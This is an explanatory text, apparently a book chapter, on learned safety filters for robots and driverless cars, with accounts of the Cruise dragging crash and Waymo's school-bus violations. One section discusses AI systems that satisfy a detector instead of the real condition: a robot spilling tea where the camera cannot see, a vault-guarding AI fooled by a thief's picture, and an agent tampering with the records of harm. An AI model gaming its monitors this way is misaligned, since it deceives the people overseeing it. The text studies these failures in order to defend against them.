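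People can usually tell from a picture that tea has spilled, even if they can't write the equations for it. The designers of a *latent safety filter* therefore label pictures of failures, and neural networks learn the rest from recordings. One of these networks, a *world model*, predicts what the robot's actions will lead to.

### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the method. In their main hardware experiment, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The method has six steps:

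1. Record the robot at work. The team made 1,300 recordings. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag safely in 150 and spilled sweets in 150.
2. Compress the images. A network called an encoder turns each set of camera images into a *latent state* $z$, a list of numbers that serves as the robot's state estimate.
3. Learn the dynamics. Another network learns to predict the next latent state from the recent ones and the robot's action. Together with the encoder, it forms the world model.
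4. Label the failures. People marked the images that showed spilled sweets, and a classifier learned to give those latent states a negative score $\ell(z)$ and all others a positive one.
5. Compute a value $V(z)$ for each latent state, which is the lowest score the robot would reach from there if it did everything it could to avoid failure.
6. Override the controller when necessary. The filter predicts the latent state that a proposed action would lead to. If the value of that state is above a small margin, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action with the highest predicted value.

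The value follows a simple rule. If $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$, then

$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\}.$$

Suppose the tea is still in the mug, so the present state has a score of 0.8. Levelling the mug would lead to a state with a value of 0.2, and tilting it further would lead to one with a value of −0.5. The value of the present state is 0.2, because the robot can still avoid a spill by levelling the mug. A moment later the tea is moving so fast that even levelling would lead to a state with a value of −0.1. The score is still positive because nothing has spilled yet, but the value is now −0.1 because a spill has become unavoidable.

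A neural network learns to approximate these values by trial and error using the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill thousands of real bags.

The method can detect a failure before it happens. In one simulated task, the arm had to lift a block from between two others, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. In one sequence, the value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, a block fell in 20% of runs with the filter, compared with 36% without it.

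For the Skittles test, the team deliberately trained a bad controller that lifted the bag by its closed end. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but about one run in four still spilled something. Most of these spills lost less than 5% of the bag's contents, whereas the unfiltered controller often lost about 85%. This is a big improvement for sweets, but the same spill rate would be far too high for hot tea.

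### Recognition, prediction and rule in one model

In the robots described so far, software estimates the state and a separate rule checks it. In a latent safety filter, the latent state is the estimate, the learned dynamics provide the prediction and the classifier provides the trigger condition. All three depend on the same encoder. If the encoder represents a full mug and an empty one the same way, the state estimate omits the tea, the world model predicts no spill and the classifier detects no failure. No part of the system has the information needed to correct the others.

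Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect calculation would only ensure that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". They tested this with a simulated car whose world model had learned from recordings with no right turns. The filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This made the filter too cautious, because the model lacked a means of escape. If the model lacks a hazard, the filter will instead class some unsafe states as safe. For example, if none of the recordings shows a mug overflowing, the model has no basis for predicting that one will.

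Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, that an error in observation, memory or prediction can lead to an unsafe decision, so accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe. For example, a model could predict nearly every pixel of a kitchen scene correctly but get the few that show tea overflowing wrong.

The substitution test is also harder to apply, because nobody knows what the "true" latent state would be. Nakamura and colleagues could run something like it on their simulated car because they knew its exact position. A filter that received the position kept the car safe in runs from 246 of 250 starting points, compared with 240 for the filter that used images. The rest of the method was the same, so the learned world model probably accounts for the difference. Making the same comparison for a bag of sweets would require recording the position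 of every sweet.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

Designers can try to detect a bad prediction by training several prediction networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. A filter called UNISafe does this and treats a state as unsafe when the difference is large.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement among the networks stayed low until the car hit an obstacle, because none of them had any data from a slippery road and they all made much the same wrong prediction. This is a common-cause failure, like that of two person detectors trained on the same photographs.

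Another filter, ACoFi, compares the estimated value of a state with an updated estimate one step later. It also failed, and the car crashed, because both estimates came from the same wrong model and were therefore consistent with each other.

Cao and Bansal compare the world model with the camera instead. At each step, the model predicts a latent state $\hat{z}_t$, and the encoder then computes $z_t$ with the help of the new image. The distance between them,

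$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert,$$

measures how wrong the prediction was. In the slippery zone it rose sharply. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius, searches the latent states within that radius of its next prediction, and acts on the lowest value it finds. When the predictions are good, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes.

An adaptive form of conformal prediction sets the radius. In these experiments, the target was for the error to exceed the radius in 20% of steps. After each such miss, the filter lowers an internal setting by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius. After each step without a miss, it raises the setting by 0.01. One miss therefore cancels four steps without one, which keeps the long-run share of misses near 20% even if conditions change.

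The team tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With an ordinary, imperfect world model, the filter had fewer failures than any rival. The researchers then delayed the camera images or changed the length of the model's time steps. In these tests, the new filter completed the most tasks and failed much less often than ACoFi or the original latent filter. UNISafe failed even less often, but largely because it kept intervening until the arm stalled.

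The tests of UNISafe, the new filter, also included 480 trials on a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, half of which would have missed the bin without a filter. When the images were ten frames old (about two-thirds of a second), the best rival filter rescued 50% fewer of the bad throws than UNISafe. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also rescued many throws, while the other two filters prevented few failures.

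These results are better evidence than the accompanying theorem. With the settings used on the real arm, the theorem guarantees only that, with 75% probability, the error will exceed the radius in at most about 56% of the steps in a ten-second run. It also covers prediction errors rather than accidents, and Cao and Bansal say that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

Comparing the model's predictions with camera images also can't reveal what the camera doesn't capture. If a worker is hidden behind a pallet, both the predicted scene and the camera image lack the worker, so the error is small and the filter relaxes. The method can also react only after an error occurs, and with a mug of tea, the first large error may not appear until the tea spills.

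### Constraints in plain language

A latent safety filter covers only the failures its classifier has learned. A robot that has learned not to spill tea needs new training before it will also protect a vase. Tabbara and colleagues therefore trained a single filter that takes the constraint as text, such as "avoid the wine bottle".

When a simulated arm moved a block past several objects, the filter reduced collisions with the forbidden ones from 76% of runs to 46%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 100% to 40%. The filter did respond to the text in a separate test that steered the arm towards one object at a time. The arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and an object the text didn't mention in 74%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, these figures were 52% and 60%, so it barely distinguished forbidden objects from unmentioned ones.

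Even here, the researchers defined failure as a distance, which the simulator measured exactly. A filter against spills needs something else to label the failures. They tested whether vision-language models could do it, using 500 images, half of which showed the robot breaking a constraint. These are five of the eleven models:

| Model | Failures it detected | Safe images it classed as safe |
|---|---|---|
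| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |

RoboBrain2.5-8B has an overall accuracy of 50.8% on this test, which is hardly better than guessing. If a robot failed in only one image out of 100, the same model would be right 99% of the time, and a designer who looked only at overall accuracy might install it. Anyone judging such a detector needs to know what share of the failures it catches.

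Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy but still missed nearly half the failures. It did worse on short sequences of images, detecting only 37.6% of the failures in them. Part of the problem is basic perception, as the model could name the object in the robot's gripper only 74% of the time. Google has since released a successor, which may do better. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that current models might help label training data but are not reliable enough to define failure for a working filter.

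Adding the constraint to the robot's own instructions would be simpler, but Tabbara and colleagues give two examples where this failed with $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model. When told not to hit or grasp any object, it tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. When told to open a drawer without touching anything else, it picked up the bowl and put it on top of the drawer. Each instruction covered the situation, and in the second example the model had located the bowl well enough to pick it up, so these look like failures to enforce the rule. The likely cause is that the training data contained no such instructions, in which case a better camera would not have helped.

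### How planning makes a small error rate worse

A robot that plans with a world model checks many possible plans, discards those that its filter rejects, and carries out the best of the rest. Suppose it considers 1,000 dangerous plans, and the filter has a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing each one as safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

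The robot picks the highest-scoring plan that passed the filter, and dangerous plans often score well because they save time. The quickest way to carry tea across a room, for example, is to swing around the table without slowing down. The planner may therefore select a dangerous plan that the filter wrongly passed, even though a random choice from the hundreds that passed would seldom land on it. Reducing the 63% to one in 10,000 would require a filter error rate of one in ten million per plan.

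Real errors are rarely independent. If they all come from one gap in the training data, the chance that at least one dangerous plan passes may be well below 63%. But when one does, many will pass together, and the planner can choose the one it scores highest.

A filter's own search for a safe action can lead it to a dangerous one that it wrongly accepts. When Tabbara and colleagues' filter rejects an action, it samples up to 200 alternatives and takes the one closest to the rejected action that its value network accepts. This worked better overall than taking the safety controller's first suggestion, but it favours actions just inside the boundary of what the network accepts, where a small error matters most. If all 200 samples were dangerous and the network had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly accepting each, it would accept at least one about 18% of the time.

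Adding an independent detector that checks only the final plan helps, as long as the planner can't keep submitting alternatives until one passes. Otherwise, the detector becomes part of the search, and a long enough search will find the detector's mistakes too. It is safer to allow only a few attempts and then have the robot stop.

### Satisfying the detector instead of the condition

A planner may exploit a detector's mistakes in a single search, but training can teach a robot to exploit them habitually. Suppose a care robot loses points whenever a camera detects spilled tea on the floor. It could learn to hurry and spill tea only where the table hides the floor from the camera, just as a robot can learn to point its camera away from people. The robot would then avoid the penalty while still spilling tea. This gap between what a detector registers and what it was meant to detect is a central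 problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI uses a learned model to predict what the vault's camera will show, and people approve a plan if the predicted video looks good. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted video will still look good. Yet the model may represent the theft in its internal state, because it had to work out what would happen in order to predict the video.

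Christiano and his co-authors asked how to train a *reporter*, a component that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the model represents gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, which is when people need the reporter. The researchers considered a series of training methods and found a possible way for each to produce the wrong reporter.

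The Skittles filter has the same weakness on a small scale. Its classifier was trained on images in which a person could see an apparent failure, so it may have learned to detect whether a person would see a spill from these cameras, rather than whether sweets have spilled. The difference doesn't matter as long as the cameras cover the whole table.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger and colleagues, 2023) later made this testable with four text datasets in which several measurements can all wrongly indicate success. The paper's methods for telling real success from false beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not solve the problem. Robot designers have an advantage because they can add a physical measurement that plays no part in training or planning. For example, a scale under the tray would show that the mug had become lighter, wherever the tea went.

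### A bound on harm when the model may be wrong

A designer who can't be sure a world model is right could consider many models and act on the most worrying one that still fits the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out what this could guarantee. Each model, which they call a *theory*, gives a probability that an action will cause harm.

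Suppose a robot is about to carry a travel mug quickly, and has three theories about the lid:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of a spill |
|---|---|---|
| The lid is sealed | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The lid is loose | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| The lid is missing | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The chance of a spill, averaged over the theories, is about 4%. If the lid is loose, the true chance is 30%, about seven times as high.

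One of their results uses the theory with the largest product of the two numbers. Here that is the loose-lid theory, so the estimated risk is 30%. The researchers prove that, after enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk. But they don't show how much data is enough, and the proof requires independent observations from an unchanging source. A robot whose actions affect what it sees next doesn't meet that requirement.

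Another result drops the requirement. Rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and those above it. Call the theories that remain $T_\alpha$. The bound is the highest risk that any of them gives:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \leq \max_{\tau \in T_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the robot keeps the sealed and loose lids, and the bound is 30%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it also keeps the missing lid, and the bound is 90%.

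The bound holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability. If the three theories started out equally likely, the guaranteed probability is about 97% for $\alpha = 0.01$ and about 85% for $\alpha = 0.05$.

The bound is guaranteed only if the true theory is on the list, so it can't be relied on if the mug is cracked and no theory allows for cracks. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it also makes the robot more cautious. With a million equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00000005. The robot would then have to keep almost every theory that the data hadn't thoroughly ruled out, and one of those would probably predict disaster.

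The experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows this trade-off. Their agent plays a game with ten options, each of which pays a random reward. If a payout exceeds a limit, an explosion ends the game, so the most profitable options are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts up to 25 turns, and the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories of the payouts. Over 10,000 games, a small $\alpha$ prevented most explosions but rejected almost every option, so the agent earned little. A large $\alpha$ allowed frequent explosions. At values in between, the method did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The method has a proof that averaging lacks, but it has so far shown no clear practical advantage at moderate levels of caution.

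The paper also considers an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when the system records it. While the recording works, the two make identical predictions, so the data can't favour either. For a small enough $\alpha$, the robot will probably keep both theories, and since it acts on the more worrying one, it can avoid a first act of tampering. This partly answers the problem of the diamond, because the robot doesn't have to know which theory people meant. But if the recording fails, the data will favour the theory about records, perhaps strongly. This could happen without any tampering, for example if a broken sensor reports a dry floor after a spill.

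Many steps remain before a robot could use the bound. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in that estimate, the same problem that arises in planning.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a broader proposal that Bengio also co-wrote. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify trust in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a serious failure. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

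Their design combines a world model with a *safety specification*, which defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier*. The verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or has at most a certain probability of violating it.

They grade world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator, such as the one in a latent safety filter, is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully checked the model's account of causes and effects, and at level 4 somebody has proved that the model is consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications have a separate scale from 0 to 7, on which a plain-language rule interpreted by a black-box AI is at level 2. A latent safety filter also lacks a verifier, since a neural network estimates its values and nobody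 proves them correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong, and show how to allow for it. If a plan is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Like the limit for the shielded aircraft, this guarantee weakens with every step. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and ten steps a second, it falls to 55% after a minute and almost zero after an hour. Someone also has to determine $\varepsilon$, which takes the same kind of long, careful testing as measuring how often a detector misses people.

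### Proofs about a model and the real world

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem to whether the world model matches the world. Others make the same kind of objection to Mobileye's driving rules. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson similarly argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules, and that a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the lander would land intact.

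Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the actual figure is 20 or 45. If a model allows for everything that could happen, a proof that holds in the model also holds in the world. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare incoming data with the model and switch to a more cautious controller when they differ. She also argues that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

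The guarantee depends on the world model being right, so it makes sense for a monitor to keep checking the model. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore goes too far in saying that a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But a monitor has the same limits as Cao and Bansal's filter.

Ammann's main reply is sound in principle but demanding. For the warehouse robot, a model that allows for everything would have to include a possible worker behind every pallet. This amounts to the rule about evidence and slows the robot in the same way. For tea in a mug, nobody has shown that a learned world model allows for every way the tea could move. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot whose simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but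 its error had no proven limit.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as its first director. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were starting work in April 2025 on quantitative safety guarantees for real industries, as part of a £59 million programme. One of the Oxford projects was about coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

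The programme changed course that November. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved so fast that it no longer made sense to invest in specialised ones that could use the programme's tools. ARIA decided to broaden the mathematical tools instead, and cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow. Its *Safeguarded AI* page now gives cybersecurity as the main application, which is a sensible choice because software is much easier to describe exactly than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

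Verifiers have improved quickly. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents proved important security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project. The system also correctly identified known flaws in older versions. These improvements help a robot only if someone can supply a trustworthy world model and specification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that robots and other agents learn world models with a measurable error, in a form that a verifier can analyse. Some of the components exist, but the paper presents the combination as a goal for future research. Until someone achieves it for hazards like spilling and scalding, a latent safety filter is better suited to preventing some accidents than to serving as the only protection against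 them.

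## What the robot should do when it doubts what it sees

The robot still has to do something when a learned filter can't be relied on or a shield has no permitted action left. A *fallback* is what it does when it can no longer trust its recognition, such as slowing, stopping or asking a person. The robot has to notice that recognition has become unreliable and then act safely without it. Acting safely is difficult because most fallbacks also depend on recognising something.

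### Noticing that recognition is unreliable

The simplest check is whether the sensors work. Software can confirm that the warehouse robot's scanner sent a reading in the last tenth of a second, that the camera image isn't black or frozen, and that the scanner still measures the right distance to a fixed part of the robot's frame. These checks detect faults but not functional insufficiencies, which is why the Tempe car reported no sensor failures.

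Comparing sensors catches some of what self-checks miss. If the scanner measures an object three metres ahead and the camera software reports an empty floor, one of them is wrong. The robot usually can't tell which, so it should assume the more dangerous reading is correct until it has a better view. Comparing sensors doesn't help if a pallet hides a worker from both, because their readings will match.

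The robot can also check whether its estimate is physically possible. A person can't vanish from the middle of an open floor, so if a tracked worker seems to, the tracker has lost them. Warehouse workers also often disappear behind pallets, which doesn't indicate an error, but in either case the worker is still nearby. The robot can keep the worker in its estimate as a circle around their last known position that grows at walking speed. At 1.6 metres per second, the circle has a radius of 3.2 metres after two seconds. The robot should delete the circle only when its sensors have covered the whole area and found nobody there.

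### Images unlike the training data

A detector is less reliable on images that differ from those it learned from, so designers often add a check for unfamiliar inputs, known as *out-of-distribution detection*. One common method uses the network's *features*, the list of numbers $z$ that it computes from an image before choosing a label. For each label, the designers record the average features $\mu$ in the training images and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how much they vary. The distance of a new image from that label is then

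$$D = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

With $\Sigma$ included, a difference of 2 counts for little in a feature that normally varies by 5, but for a lot in one that normally varies by 0.1. If $D$ is above a threshold for every label, the robot treats the image as unfamiliar.

Suppose the check flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Only about 2% of the flagged images will then be unfamiliar, and at ten images a second the robot will get a false alarm about every two seconds. The designers could require eight flags in the last ten images before the robot reacts, which would remove most isolated false alarms, but the robot would then need most of a second to react.

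As a check, Hu (2026) used a classifier to predict when a simulated car would misjudge a person. By a rough estimate from Hu's figures, it caught about 77% of the encounters that would have ended unsafely and rejected 3% of the harmless ones. By contrast, the language models that Cui and colleagues tested tended to be needlessly cautious.

Confident errors are especially hard to catch. Suppose a worker in brown overalls kneels with their back to the camera, and the detector labels them as a carton with a score of 0.98. The network probably chose that label because the features it computed for the worker look like those of a carton, so $D$ is small and the check finds nothing unusual. A check that doesn't use those features, such as one that detects that the "carton" has moved, is more likely to catch the error.

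### What each fallback needs to know

| Fallback | What the robot still has to know | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | How far ahead its working sensors can detect a hazard | It reaches an undetected hazard anyway, only later |
| Stop | That it has room to stop, and that this is a safe place to stand | It throws its load or blocks an emergency exit |
| Retreat | That the way back is clear and nobody is caught on or under it | It runs over or drags someone |
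| Continue cautiously | That its remaining sensors cover the dangers on the route | It meets a danger that they don't cover |
| Ask a person | That it can safely wait, and that the person can see what matters | It gets a wrong answer, or none |

Slowing down only helps if the robot uses the extra time. In 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software might let a car slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads, according to AutoSoftToday's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

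Every fallback has its own trigger condition, so the robot has to recognise that it needs a fallback, and often which one, when its recognition is least reliable.

For self-driving cars, the usual fallback is to reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped state that is meant to reduce the risk of a crash, though it isn't necessarily the safest option available. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says the definition should include a minimum standard. He argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't qualify as level 4, the level at which a car must handle its own fallback.

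### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from reports that Cruise commissioned.

The Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car's software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she walked across its lane. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her path. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph.

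Less than a second later, the Cruise software lost track of her, and from then on it identified her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have prevented the collision, but the car sped up slightly. Half a second later, it sent commands to brake and steer because the software had detected "occupied space" ahead.

The car could do this without identifying her because its designers had it treat an unidentified obstacle as a possible vulnerable road user. Koopman counts this among the things that went right. But the response came too late, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph, half a mile per hour below its peak speed.

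A growing circle might have prevented this second impact. The software first lost track of her two seconds before the Cruise car hit her. If she was in the middle of the Nissan's lane at that point, a circle growing at walking speed would have reached the Cruise car's lane about a second later, when the car still had time to stop.

After a collision, the car was programmed either to stay where it was or to pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car's own body largely hid the woman from its laser sensors, and the software registered a side impact, although the left front wheel had run over her and she was trapped underneath.

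The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car's sensors picked up evidence that something was wrong. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. A front wheel spun because her body was holding the car back, and this wheel slip eventually triggered a degraded mode that stopped the car. The software never recognised that a person was trapped. If it had not detected the wheel slip, the car might have driven on for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over.

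By the substitution test, the dragging was a recognition failure, since the car would presumably have stayed still if it had recognised what kind of collision this was. But a better rule would have made the error harmless. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, which Koopman suggests could explain why its designers favoured pulling over.

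In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and updated the part that detects collisions. It said that a car with the update would have stayed still. Cruise also estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's cars now drive more than four million miles a week. A fleet driving that far with Cruise's old software could expect such a collision every three to 25 weeks.

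The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had gone out of business by then.

### Waymo and the school buses

The Cruise car moved before anyone could advise it. A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped, requested help and waited for the answer, but still did the wrong thing.

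Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to do this. NHTSA opened an investigation that October, after a media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes one cause. The cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were obstructing it, and drove on to get out of its way.

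These cars had treated the bus as something to yield to, so a better bus detector would not have helped. The prediction was wrong, and the software gave priority to the wrong rule. Waymo changed the priority, so staying put for an active school bus now outranks clearing the way. This was a good choice because it still works if the prediction is wrong again. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on November 17 and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them on December 10.

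FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which brought the total in Austin to 24. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the school district had lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in early December, but two or three more violations followed. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school.

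The violation on January 12, 2026 had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped to pick up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

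Five other vehicles passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car, and nobody crashed. The account does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer. The NTSB is also reviewing a case from March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gives the query's number, RQ26006, and its opening date, November 6. A query is not a finding that the repair failed. The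 repair may have fixed the cause it addressed but not others, such as a wrong answer from a person.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the lack of citations partly reflects how people detect violations. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that every school bus in Austin has cameras to detect them, whereas reports from Atlanta have depended on somebody noticing. The period also includes the summer holidays.

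Waymo has said that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, while Koopman roughly estimates that they have done perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require counting how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus. Koopman also asks when a company should take its cars off the road while it works on a repair. This question matters more for a fleet than for a single driver. Austin's police say about 98% of people who received one of these violations in the autumn term did not receive a second, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a mistake by one is likely to recur in others until the company changes the software.

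### What a person's answer is worth

A remote agent can bring knowledge that the software lacks, but agents make mistakes too. Suppose the car's software puts the probability that the bus's signals are active at 90%, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After the agent answers "No", the probability is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16.$$

A car that drove on after every such "No" would pass an active school bus about one time in six. To reduce this to one in a thousand, agents would have to give no more than about one wrong answer in 9,000. The car should therefore treat the answer as evidence and combine it with what its own sensors detect.

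If an agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car only waits, but a wrong "No" may send it into a child. It therefore makes sense for the car to act immediately on an answer that makes it more cautious, and to require confirmation before acting on one that lets it go. It could ask a second agent or wait until the bus folds in its stop arms. In 2026 Senator Markey's office asked seven companies about their remote staff, and all seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this claim.

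The wording of the question also matters. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. "Is the stop arm out?" would be easier to answer correctly.

The agent also needs a clear and current picture. Remote agents see through the car's own cameras, so anything that hides a person from the car probably hides them from the agent too. A delay of a few seconds can make a correct answer wrong if the bus puts out its stop arm in the meantime. In a warehouse, somebody can walk over and look behind the pallet, where the robot can't see.

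### When a whole fleet asks for help

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came in at once that they caused a backlog, and some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

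During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data that city officials cited in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes and that Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

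Asking a remote agent for help can work for one car but fail when many cars need help at once. In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If 200 requests arrive each minute, 600 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last in the queue will wait about four minutes more. A company that plans for the average number of requests will have too few agents when one event confuses all its cars.

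More staff might not have been enough. Smith points out that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered may have mattered. A wider power cut could also have disabled the wireless network, and then no car could have received help.

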